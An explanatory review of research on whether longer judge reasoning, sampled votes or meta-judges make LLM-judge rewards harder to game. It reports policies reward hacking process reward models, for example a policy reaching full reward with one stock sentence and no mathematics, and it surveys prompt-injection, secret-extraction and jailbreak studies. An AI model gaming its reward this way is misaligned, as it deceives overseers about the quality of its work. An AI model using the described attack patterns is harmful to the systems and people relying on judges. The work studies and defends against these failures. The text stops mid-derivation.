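# Does more judge reasoning and test-time compute make rewards harder to game?

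## How a judge becomes a reward, and how more compute can be spent on it

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Judges began as a cheap substitute for human graders on chatbot benchmarks, where a wrong verdict does little more than give a model the wrong rank. Developers now also use judges' scores to train models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the judge grades it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

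Using a judge as the reward is attractive where no simple rule can check the work. Simple code can compare a number with a reference answer or run a program's unit tests, but it cannot grade an essay or a piece of advice. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on human comparisons of answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides reward models into two types. A discriminative reward model maps an answer directly to a number. A generative reward model writes text, such as a critique, and the training code extracts the score from that text.

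A model that writes its judgment can also write a longer one, write several, or have another model check it. Each of these uses more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than while learning. They often make judges more accurate, but whether they also make the reward harder to exploit depends on how training uses the scores to update the policy.

### From a score to a policy

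The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, so the optimization pressure comes entirely from N. The judge's mistakes rarely matter when N is two, but when N is ten thousand, the winner may well be the answer whose score is most wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does change the weights. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the original work, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

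advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge gives 1 to one answer out of eight and 0 to the rest, the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.54, and if it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero.

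So a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm under GRPO. The harm comes from errors that raise one answer's score relative to the others in its group. These errors do the most damage on hard prompts, where honest attempts mostly fail and a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only "success" in its group. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that, in groups of eight, an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times the advantage on hard prompts that it earned on easy ones. In their runs, exploitation took hold only on the hard prompts.

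### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the judge while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports a stark case involving process reward models, which score a solution step by step instead of grading only the final answer. Two of these models served as the sole reward for training a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) with GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while solving under 4% of the problems.

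The two reward models failed in different ways. The Skywork model estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the reward. The policy trained against it drifted towards elaborate, flawed reasoning. Reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 3–4%. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the reward. The policy trained against it ended up writing just one stock opening sentence, which contained no mathematics and so no wrong step. Reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

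Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model had been rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On a fresh set of problems, the untrained policy's average reward was 0.246 and the trained policy's was 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, so by this measure 43% of the gain came from style. The 57% that remained after rewording did not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since there was no matching rise in accuracy.

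A policy this small had little chance of solving AIME problems under any reward, so its flat accuracy does not show that a better judge would have taught it to solve them. The case does show how completely reward can separate from quality. But these reward models score without writing out any reasoning first, so it is unclear whether a reasoning judge would have prevented the separation.

### The overoptimization curves

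Attempts to measure this separation go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against one of these smaller models, the training judge, and tracked the gold judge's score without using it to optimize the policy. Both scores rose at first. Later the training judge's score kept rising while the gold judge's score fell, which they called overoptimization.

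They plotted gold reward against the distance the policy had moved, and for distance they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer that the optimized policy writes, compute the logarithm of how much more probable it is under that policy than under the starting one, and average over many answers. The result is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the two come apart. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

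best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast real quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the training judge's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues attributed b mostly to outputs unlike anything in the judge's training data.

For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and reaches zero at d = 10, where optimization has produced no net gain. The peak lies at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b), so a judge with half the b and the same a would double both. One precise meaning of "harder to game" is therefore that the peak comes later and is higher, though the gold reward still falls after it.

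The example shows the right shape but not a realistic scale. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly. Sixteen samples give a d of about 1.4. The largest search that Gao and colleagues ran, with N = 60,000, gives about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take some 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further and uses far more KL for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the two methods.

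The curves have held up fairly well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the effect of the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Letting the KL divergence exceed log M risks overoptimization. More comparisons raise that limit, but only logarithmically, so going from a thousand to a million increases the maximum gain by only about 40%.

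None of this work varied how long the judge reasons. In the 2022 experiments, b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, and more data also helped, but every judge produced its score in one pass. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their policies were capable enough to actively manipulate a judge, and thought the curves might stop holding once policies were.

### Three ways to spend more on the judge

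The most direct way to use more compute is to let the judge reason longer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the two basic designs: an answer-only judge, which gives its verdict immediately, and a reasoning judge, which first writes a chain of thought and then gives a verdict that depends on it. The reasoning judge's thinking budget is the number of reasoning tokens it may use on one judgment. In principle, a bigger budget leaves room to redo a calculation or notice that a confident answer contains no argument.

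Another way to use more compute is to sample several judgments of the same output and merge them by averaging, summing or majority vote, as the generative reward model DeepSeek-GRM does. Merging cancels errors that vary between samples, but not errors that most samples share. Raychev and colleagues found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 judgments modestly raised accuracy on a fixed test set, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra compute during policy training.

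A system can also use more compute to run a meta-judge, which evaluates the judge's judgments rather than the original outputs. For instance, it can check whether a critique points to a real flaw, or whether the score follows from the critique. The system can then drop or down-weight bad judgments, or train the judge to write better ones. This helps only to the extent that the meta-judge catches what the judge missed.

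All of this takes a lot of compute inside a training loop, because every sample needs a grade. A single run in the study by Lyu and colleagues, with a small policy and 300 training steps, needed 76,800 judgments. Sixteen votes on each would raise that to about 1.2 million. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set aside as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy. A larger judge also takes more compute. When an experiment changes the judge's size or training along with its reasoning, it is hard to tell which change helped.

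### Three tests of a judge

Claims that extra compute makes a judge "more robust" are based on three kinds of measurement, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

Static accuracy, a judge's agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of outputs, is the easiest measure to take and the most often reported. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use prompts and answers from elsewhere, while in training the judge sees only the training prompts and the current policy's answers. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores predict performance in best-of-N selection well but calls them necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on that benchmark and the quality of the policies trained with them. Similarly,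 Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges had higher static accuracy but usually trained policies that the gold judge rated lower. It makes sense that static accuracy should carry over better to best-of-N, which stays close to the starting policy, but Liu, Xu and colleagues doubt in their survey that it is dependable even there.

A separate test measures a judge's resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Testers collect bad outputs designed to win approval and measure the share of each kind that the judge accepts, which is its false-positive rate. This reveals flaws that an ordinary benchmark misses. But as Lyu and colleagues note, these tests show only what a judge would accept, and a policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces outputs that trigger it.

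The hardest test of a judge is to train a policy against it and check whether its scores diverge from a gold judge's scores or from the true answers. In this test, the attack changes as the policy trains. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this is more demanding because the policy's outputs move away from the data the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

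The process reward models show how much the results of the last two tests can differ. Before any policy training, Tiwari and colleagues searched for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then attached them to flawed solutions of eight new problems. The smaller Skywork model's average score tripled, from 0.305 to 0.924, while the Qwen model's fell slightly, from 0.287 to 0.245. Anyone choosing a reward on that evidence would have picked Qwen, but in training the Qwen model gave full marks to a policy that solved nothing. Eight problems is a small sample, but the training result is clear. Evidence from training should count most when judging whether a reward is hard to game, but it is also the scarcest because it takes the most resources to get.

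Researchers disagree about what extra judge compute can do. Some expect longer reasoning to make a judge harder to fool, while others expect more from sampling many judgments or judging the judgments themselves. Sceptics think that what a policy exploits depends on the judge's blind spots rather than its effort. The evidence is disputed on four points: whether a larger thinking budget protects against text written to sway the judge, what happens when policies train against reasoning judges, whether the protection some studies find comes from thinking, model size or training, and whether judge compute must grow with optimization pressure.

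## The view that longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool

The case for longer reasoning is that a model that answers without reasoning has to react at once to everything in its input, including any text put there to mislead it. A model that reasons first can reread its instructions, notice that part of the input is meant to divert it, and check its answer before committing to it, even if nobody foresaw the attack.

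That last point matters a lot to people who work on adversarial robustness, which is how reliably a model answers correctly when someone has designed the input to mislead it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data and so works best against the attacks its designers thought of. Making models larger had brought limited gains, if any. Reasoning looked more promising because a developer can increase it without knowing what the attacker will try, and because it tends to improve ordinary performance too.

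Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave this view its main early support in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They made the limited argument that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to inputs unlike those it trained on. To resist an attack, the model must also be able to tell instructions from data, some rule must cover the case, and the model must know that rule. They compared this to a legal system in which someone else writes the law and the model is the judge, who does better with time to think.

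One of their published reasoning traces illustrates this. The input contained 22 fake worked examples, all giving the answer 42, inside a block of text that the model was instructed to ignore. The reasoning started with the option of following the pattern, then returned to the instruction and reached the conclusion that only the final question counted. The model then multiplied 66 by 53 correctly.

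### What the OpenAI experiments measured

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so the results don't describe current models. They varied compute by requesting more or less reasoning effort, the same setting used to improve the models' ordinary performance. They didn't train either model against the attacks or tell it what kind of attack to expect.

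Most of the tasks were deliberately simple. The model had to add or multiply two numbers, or solve a problem from a mathematics benchmark, while an attacker controlled a block of text that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In other tasks, the model answered a factual question from a web page containing planted instructions, followed a set of clear rules, refused harmful requests, or classified altered images.

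The attack methods varied just as much. The simplest filled the prompt with fake examples. A more adaptive one used a second language model, which had up to 25 attempts and used its failures to improve later ones. The most powerful replaced words with numerical vectors optimized directly against the target model, which requires access to its weights.

On the arithmetic tasks, for any fixed number of fake examples, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, however, success first rose with compute, probably because a model that barely reasons cannot do the extra multiplication. Planted instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings. Optimized vectors were harder to resist. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but the attack still succeeded with enough vectors, and the model was most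 vulnerable when its own task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

The team also asked forty human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of compute, without telling them which level they faced. Testers still succeeded at the highest level, but a successful attack took 22.6 attempts on average, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The averages at the three levels in between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so most of the increase came from the first and last steps. Attacks that worked at one level also sometimes worked at others, succeeding 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three.

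Zaremba and colleagues also reported where the method failed. With harmful requests, the attacking model usually found a more innocent wording within a few attempts, and extra compute made little difference. They attributed this to ambiguity, because once the wording had changed, it was no longer clear that answering broke any rule. They also found that some inputs could make a model cut its reasoning short. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. In other cases the model got stuck in long, unproductive loops. Although more reasoning helped on average, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on cases with a typical amount, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest.

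### How close this comes to grading

None of these tasks asked a model to grade anything. In the arithmetic tasks, the model could safely ignore the suspicious text, but a judge has to assess that text because it is part of the job of grading the answer. The judge can refuse to obey an instruction hidden in an essay, but persuasive writing can still sway its assessment without giving any instruction.

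Rules for grading are also less clear than rules for arithmetic. If a rubric asks for a helpful, well-argued answer, many answers can satisfy its wording but not its intent. Grading resembles the harmful requests in this way, and more compute did not help there. Grading can also combine a hard task for the judge with a simple goal for the attacker. Finding the error in a long proof may take a lot of work, while the policy only needs the judge to give a high score.

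The view is more plausible when the judge has a definite standard to apply. Checking a calculation against a reference solution is much closer to the OpenAI tasks, and more time should help the judge do it. Even then, a policy could in principle happen on answers that cut the judge's reasoning short or make it loop. Developers could spot an unusually short chain fairly easily, but a long one is harder to interpret because difficult answers also take longer to check.

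### The same gain in open models, and its reversal

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They noted that OpenAI had only vaguely described how it scaled compute, so they used budget forcing, a simple public method in which the experimenter sets the number of reasoning tokens in advance. At that limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer. If the model starts to finish early, the software adds a word that nudges it to continue.

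Reasoning budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. On a test with unrelated instructions hidden in the data, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. On a test in which attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, it kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and about 80% at the largest. Larger budgets again did not help models refuse harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

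Wu and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to their prompts, in which they explicitly told the models not to follow any other instructions in the data. A longer reasoning budget gave the models more opportunity to recognize and follow that rule. This explanation fits OpenAI's account well. It also means that we should not expect a judge to benefit in the same way unless it has instructions for handling text meant to influence the grade.

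Wu and colleagues then assumed that an attacker could read the model's reasoning, so an attack succeeded if the unwanted content appeared either there or in the final answer. Previously, only the final answer had counted. With this change, the trend reversed, and models became less robust as they reasoned for longer. On the hidden-instruction test, R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% robust at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its robustness fell by roughly 60% on the secret-keeping test. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%. They called this an inverse scaling law.

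The explanation is a matter of probability. Suppose that each reasoning token has at least some small probability p of being one that the model should not reveal. The chance that at least one such token appears in a chain of L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in ten thousand chance of revealing the information, the chance that the model reveals it at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. A longer chain can never reduce this risk, because the model can't take back what it has already revealed. Later reasoning can, however, correct an earlier mistake before the final answer.

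The reversal therefore matters less for a judge than it may seem to. Wu and colleagues pointed out that someone planting instructions usually cares about the model's final output, so unwanted text in the reasoning does little practical harm. Similarly, a policy in training gains from the judge's verdict, because the training code usually passes on only the score. The results for hidden reasoning are therefore the relevant ones.

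A judge's reasoning does become exposed if the developer trains the policy on the judge's critiques or shows them to the policy so that it can revise its answers. The policy then has a written account of the judge's criteria. A longer critique would give the policy more information, some of it useful for honest improvement. The danger of exposure here differs somewhat from the one in the formula, because the critique contains no secret that a single token could give away.

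Hiding the reasoning also does not limit the harm when a model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues tested this by simulating calls to outside tools during the chain of thought. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one Phi-4 reasoning model went from avoiding every unsafe call to avoiding about 87% of them. A judge that runs code from the answers it grades could face the same problem. The tested models lacked built-in tool use, so the size of the effect may differ in models that have it.

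### Why compute might help only a model that is already robust

OpenAI's results on images were much weaker than its results on text. In one test, images with small changes designed to fool other vision models also misled a version of o1. Raising compute to the highest level reduced the share of images it got wrong only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, took this as a sign that once an attack has corrupted the model's representation of its input, reasoning cannot recover the missing information.

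Their explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra compute protects a model more when its training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. The input as a whole can be new, as long as the model can make sense of the parts and so still follow its instructions. Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, so the hypothesis predicts that already robust models will gain more from reasoning than fragile ones.

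To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision-language models: LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, FARE, which had a little, and Delta2, which had a lot. An attacker with full access to the model's weights adjusted an image step by step until the model named the wrong shape, colour or texture. These models do not produce long chains of thought, so the researchers added compute more crudely, by repeating a reminder in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's goal. They measured the average number of steps the attacker needed.

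| Model | Small image changes, no reminder | Small changes, five reminders | Large image changes, no reminder | Large changes, five reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

A small change here alters each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and a large one by at most 64. The reminders barely slowed attacks on the fragile model but more than doubled the work needed to attack the robust one. FARE seemed to benefit noticeably only when the changes were small, and therefore closer to those used in its training. Its results varied a lot between images, however, so the evidence for FARE is weaker than the averages suggest.

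A second experiment used the type of image that o1 had handled poorly. With a short chain of thought, accuracy on the altered images rose from 62% to 73% for Delta2 and from 56% to 65.5% for FARE. LLaVA-v1.5 rose from 38% to 44.5%, which was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. A 90-billion-parameter Llama model moved only from 27% to 27.5%, so size did not substitute for robustness. But the test used only 200 images, so LLaVA's 6.5-point gain is not clearly different from FARE's 9.5-point gain, even though only FARE's was significant.

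The closest match to a modern reasoning judge was InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Budget forcing gave it large gains on the altered images only after McDonald and colleagues had made its image-processing component more robust. The results did not fit the phrase "rich get richer" neatly, because in some versions the robustness training had already raised accuracy so much that longer reasoning added little. McDonald and colleagues suggested that the training had already produced most of the gain that reasoning could have brought.

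The hypothesis predicts that thinking will help a judge most against exploits made of familiar parts, such as a confident explanation of a wrong calculation, and least against output unlike anything in its training data. During reward training, the policy's outputs drift away from that data, so a larger thinking budget would become less useful as the need for it grew. If the hypothesis is right, one possible remedy is to train the judge on the exploits that policies find and then let it reason.

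It is uncertain how far this applies to text. Pixel changes can make a vision model misread an image while a person sees nothing wrong, but many exploits of judges are readable prose. The stock opening sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen process reward model was ordinary text, so under this hypothesis a reasoning judge should not be fooled by it. Nobody has a good way to tell in advance how far a text is from a judge's training data, so the hypothesis is easier to apply after an exploit has appeared than before.

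### Results on newer models

The OpenAI finding is still a common starting point. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing whether a small reasoning budget could protect models built to choose actions without reasoning. Results on newer models are much less uniform than the original results.

Some studies strongly support this view. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) attacked models over several turns of conversation and succeeded against Kimi K2 97% of the time in standard mode but 42% with thinking switched on. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model combines separate pieces of text. More reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, from 72% to 91%, though the highest setting added almost nothing further. Reasoning should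 help there, since the model has to work out what the request is before it can refuse it.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared nine reasoning models under conversational pressure. Most were more consistent than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half of the failures. A judge could fail in the same way if an answer contained a confident claim that it was correct.

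In other tests, reasoning made some models easier to fool. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that reasoning raised the attack's success rate against Qwen 3.6 from 43.5% to 95.2%, although it helped within OpenAI's GPT family and modestly helped Gemma 4, where the rate fell from 98.8% to 76.3%. In *RedPhys* (2026), planted instructions misled the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 54.6% of cases without reasoning and in about 66% with it. Attacks through altered images worked about equally well with or without reasoning, as McDonald and colleagues would expect. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also reported that reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to divert in nearly every setting, and suggested that it had made the model better at carrying out planted goals but not at detecting them.

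Several of the open models that improved in 2025 were Qwen models, so these conflicting results do not show that the family cannot benefit from longer reasoning. The results may depend on whether the model has a clear rule to return to. Reasoning helps a model carry out the task as it has interpreted it, so if the planted text has already changed that interpretation, more reasoning will help the attacker. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

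The result closest to grading is also discouraging. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asked Gemini, Claude and GPT models to identify inputs that contained attacks. With thinking on, every model scored worse on a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The thinking budgets were small (1,024 tokens or the "low" setting), and detecting an attack is different from grading an answer that contains one. Direct tests of judges' thinking budgets are better evidence about grading.

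A more basic challenge is that the reasoning may not affect the decision at all. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied how four open reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted the final decision with up to 88% accuracy. To see when the decision became fixed, they cut each chain of thought short and generated several endings from the same point. After the first 20% of the chain, the endings rarely led to different decisions. Passages that seemed to weigh both sides mostly came after the decision was fixed, and forcing the models to think for longer did not change this.

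Turning thinking on changed the decision for up to 30% of requests, but no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the models complied with more requests of both kinds, while gpt-oss refused more of both. The improvement the long-context study found in gpt-oss may therefore come partly from refusing more often.

Ri and colleagues' findings on refusal do not overturn the results on arithmetic or planted instructions, because Zaremba, Wu and their colleagues had already found that reasoning had little or no benefit for this kind of decision. The findings do show why a low rate of successful attacks is not enough evidence by itself. A judge that becomes stricter after reasoning will accept fewer bad answers, but it may also reject more good ones. If it only lowers every score by the same amount, GRPO cancels the change.

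### From resisting attacks to serving as a reward

Even if a judge resisted every attack in a fixed set, training would expose it to far more answers. The adaptive attacker in the OpenAI study had 25 attempts, whereas the small training run described earlier involved 76,800 judgments. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 answers that the policy writes. The chance of a mistake in 25 attempts is about 0.25%, so the judge will almost certainly look perfectly reliable. About eight mistakes should occur in 76,800 judgments, and training can reinforce each one.

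In the OpenAI results, the attacker's success rate tended to zero as the model's compute grew, but only when the attacker's effort was fixed. More effort raised it again. The image experiments were closer to a real search because the attacker kept adjusting its input in response to the model. In those experiments, extra compute often delayed the attack without making the model immune. With large changes to the image, fooling the most robust model took 63 steps instead of 25. Such a delay is useful if training stops early enough.

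*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a current model, GPT-5.6 Terra. An untrained attacker never succeeded, while one trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 19.4% of single attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Moving from low to high effort therefore reduced the trained attacker's success rate by 1.8 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of training the attacker.

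Their results also offer some support for the view that longer reasoning helps. An attacker trained against Terra from the start learned nothing because none of its attempts succeeded, which left nothing to reinforce. It needed to practise on weaker models first. A judge with a low enough false-positive rate might prevent gaming in the same way, because the policy would never find a first exploit to build on.

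Unlike such an attacker, a policy in ordinary training is not trained specifically to deceive the judge, so it may never try the kinds of text that a dedicated attacker would. But it also earns reward for honest answers, so it keeps learning even when no exploit has worked yet, and it may drift into one by accident. Tests with prepared attacks cannot show which of these differences matters more, so answering that question requires experiments that train policies against reasoning judges.

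## The view that many sampled judgments make a safer reward

Some researchers would rather use a judge's extra compute for many separate judgments than for one longer chain of thought. They argue that a single verdict is partly luck, because a judge that samples its text at random may notice a flaw on one reading and miss it on the next. A reward based on one reading therefore adds noise to the policy's training. They also argue that when the judge writes its own grading criteria, each reading can apply different ones, so an answer that games one criterion may do badly on the rest.

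The best-developed example is DeepSeek-GRM. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025).

### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

The judge receives a user's request and one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are grading criteria for that specific request, usually with weights. For a programming exercise, it might weight correctness at 40%, readability at 30%, handling of unusual inputs at 20% and efficiency at 10%. It then critiques the answers under those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

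Training had two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, a larger DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each set of answers with a known best answer. Liu and colleagues discarded every judgment that failed to put the best answer first, along with the sets on which all three judgments succeeded, because those sets were too easy. The second stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the judge itself rather than a policy it was grading. A simple rule set the reward at 1 if the judge's scores put the best answer strictly first, and −1 otherwise.

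To grade an answer with more compute, the system samples k judgments, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and adds up each answer's scores. In one published example, the answers were two programs for the same exercise. The first judgment gave both programs 8. The other two scored the better program higher, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so the totals were 27 and 20. Adding also gives a finer scale, since 32 judgments can produce any total from 32 to 320.

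A plain sum gives bad judgments full weight, so Liu and colleagues trained a separate meta reward model to estimate whether each judgment is right. With 32 judgments, the system adds up only the 16 that the meta model rates highest. In the example of the two programs, the meta model rated the tied judgment at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7.

### What the extra judgments added

Liu and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter judge on four sets of comparisons where the better answer is known. The table gives the average over all four and the result on one of them, PPE Correctness, which uses problems with checkable solutions. Guessing would score about 50 on PPE Correctness.

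| How the judge reached its verdict | Average of four benchmarks | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment, most probable wording | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| One judgment, sampled at random | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| 8 judgments, summed | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| 32 judgments, summed | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| 8 judgments, best half summed | 72.0 | 63.0 |
| 32 judgments, best half summed | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| 32 judgments, best one only | 71.5 | 65.2 |

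Going from one sampled judgment to 32 raised the average by 3.1 points, and most of that came with the first eight. But part of the gain only made up for points lost to random sampling. When the model always picked its most probable next word, a single judgment scored 69.9, only 1.1 points below 32 votes. Using the meta model to pick one judgment out of 32 slightly beat adding up all 32, which suggests that the choice of judgments mattered more than their number.

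Sampling more votes hardly helped on PPE Correctness. Giving the judge a correct reference answer to compare with raised its score there to 91.6. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of the judge's mistakes and found that most came from missing expert knowledge or from tasks the model could not do reliably, such as counting. Sampling 32 judgments instead of one will usually not help a judge that doesn't know the right answer.

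They also tried DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's long-reasoning model, as a judge on 300 items from RewardBench, an earlier edition of the benchmark in *RewardBench 2*. R1 scored 84.9, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 with a single judgment and 88.5 with 32 votes. R1 was the best judge on the reasoning problems, at 95.6, but scored only 73.3 on safety. The researchers took this as a sign that long chains of thought do little for judging in general. The evidence for that is thin, because the margin of error with 300 items is about four points either way, much more than the 1.1 points between R1 and the single judgment, and R1 had no special training as a judge.

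A comparison with larger models has a similar weakness. Thirty-two votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, about the same as the 88.4 from a single judgment by a 671-billion-parameter version. But the larger version had gone through only the first training stage, with fewer examples, so it might have scored higher if fully trained.

These results all concern static accuracy. Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM as a reward in online reinforcement learning to future work, and named the slowness of generative judges as an obstacle. Sampling in parallel reduces the delay but not the total compute. Developers have since trained policies on other generative reward models. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the training of one such policy, a large model called CompassMax-V3-Thinking. Its developers trained a judge that writes out its reasoning, froze it, and gave the model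 a reward of 1 when the judge found its answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The reference answer helps this judge in a way that extra votes could not help DeepSeek-GRM.

### Selecting answers with a more expensive judge

Best-of-N selection is closer to training, because the judge's scores determine which answer is kept. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, prompting reasoning models to judge mathematics and code.

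The first test measured static accuracy by having the judge find the first wrong step in a solution. It compared two ways to use more compute, which were taking a majority vote over eight sampled judgments and checking every step separately. They used about the same amount of compute because a solution had 7.6 steps on average. Voting improved accuracy, but separate checks improved it more. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, where higher is better, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 74.5 to 76.8 with voting and to 79.3 with separate checks. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters rose from 54.5 to 60.9 with voting and to 64.8 with separate checks. Using both methods together raised the scores to 82.0 for QwQ-32B and 73.7 for the smaller model.

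The reasoning judges selected from 8 answers, while ordinary reward models, which give a score without reasoning, selected from 64. Total compute was similar, and the reasoning judges did 4.3 to 6.6% better. Kim and colleagues also reported that the reasoning judges were less prone to overoptimization, since the ordinary reward models improved little or got worse as the number of answers grew.

The second claim needs some care because the ordinary reward models were tested under more optimization pressure than the reasoning judges. Under the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, picking from 64 answers moves the policy a distance d of about 1.8, while picking from 8 moves it about 1.1. The ordinary reward models did worst on code, and Kim and colleagues point out that many such models are trained only on mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that using extra compute for the judge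 can be better than using it to generate more candidate answers. It is weaker evidence about whether a policy could learn to exploit the judge, because no policy was trained against it.

### Why averaging leaves an exploit in place

To see what extra judgments do to a reward, it helps to split a judge's score into parts, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. For judgment number j of an answer y:

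sⱼ(y) = q(y) + b(y) + εⱼ(y)

Here q is the true quality, b is the judge's bias towards or against that answer, and ε is noise, which changes from one judgment to the next and averages zero. The average of k independent judgments is

average score = q(y) + b(y) + (ε₁ + … + εₖ)/k

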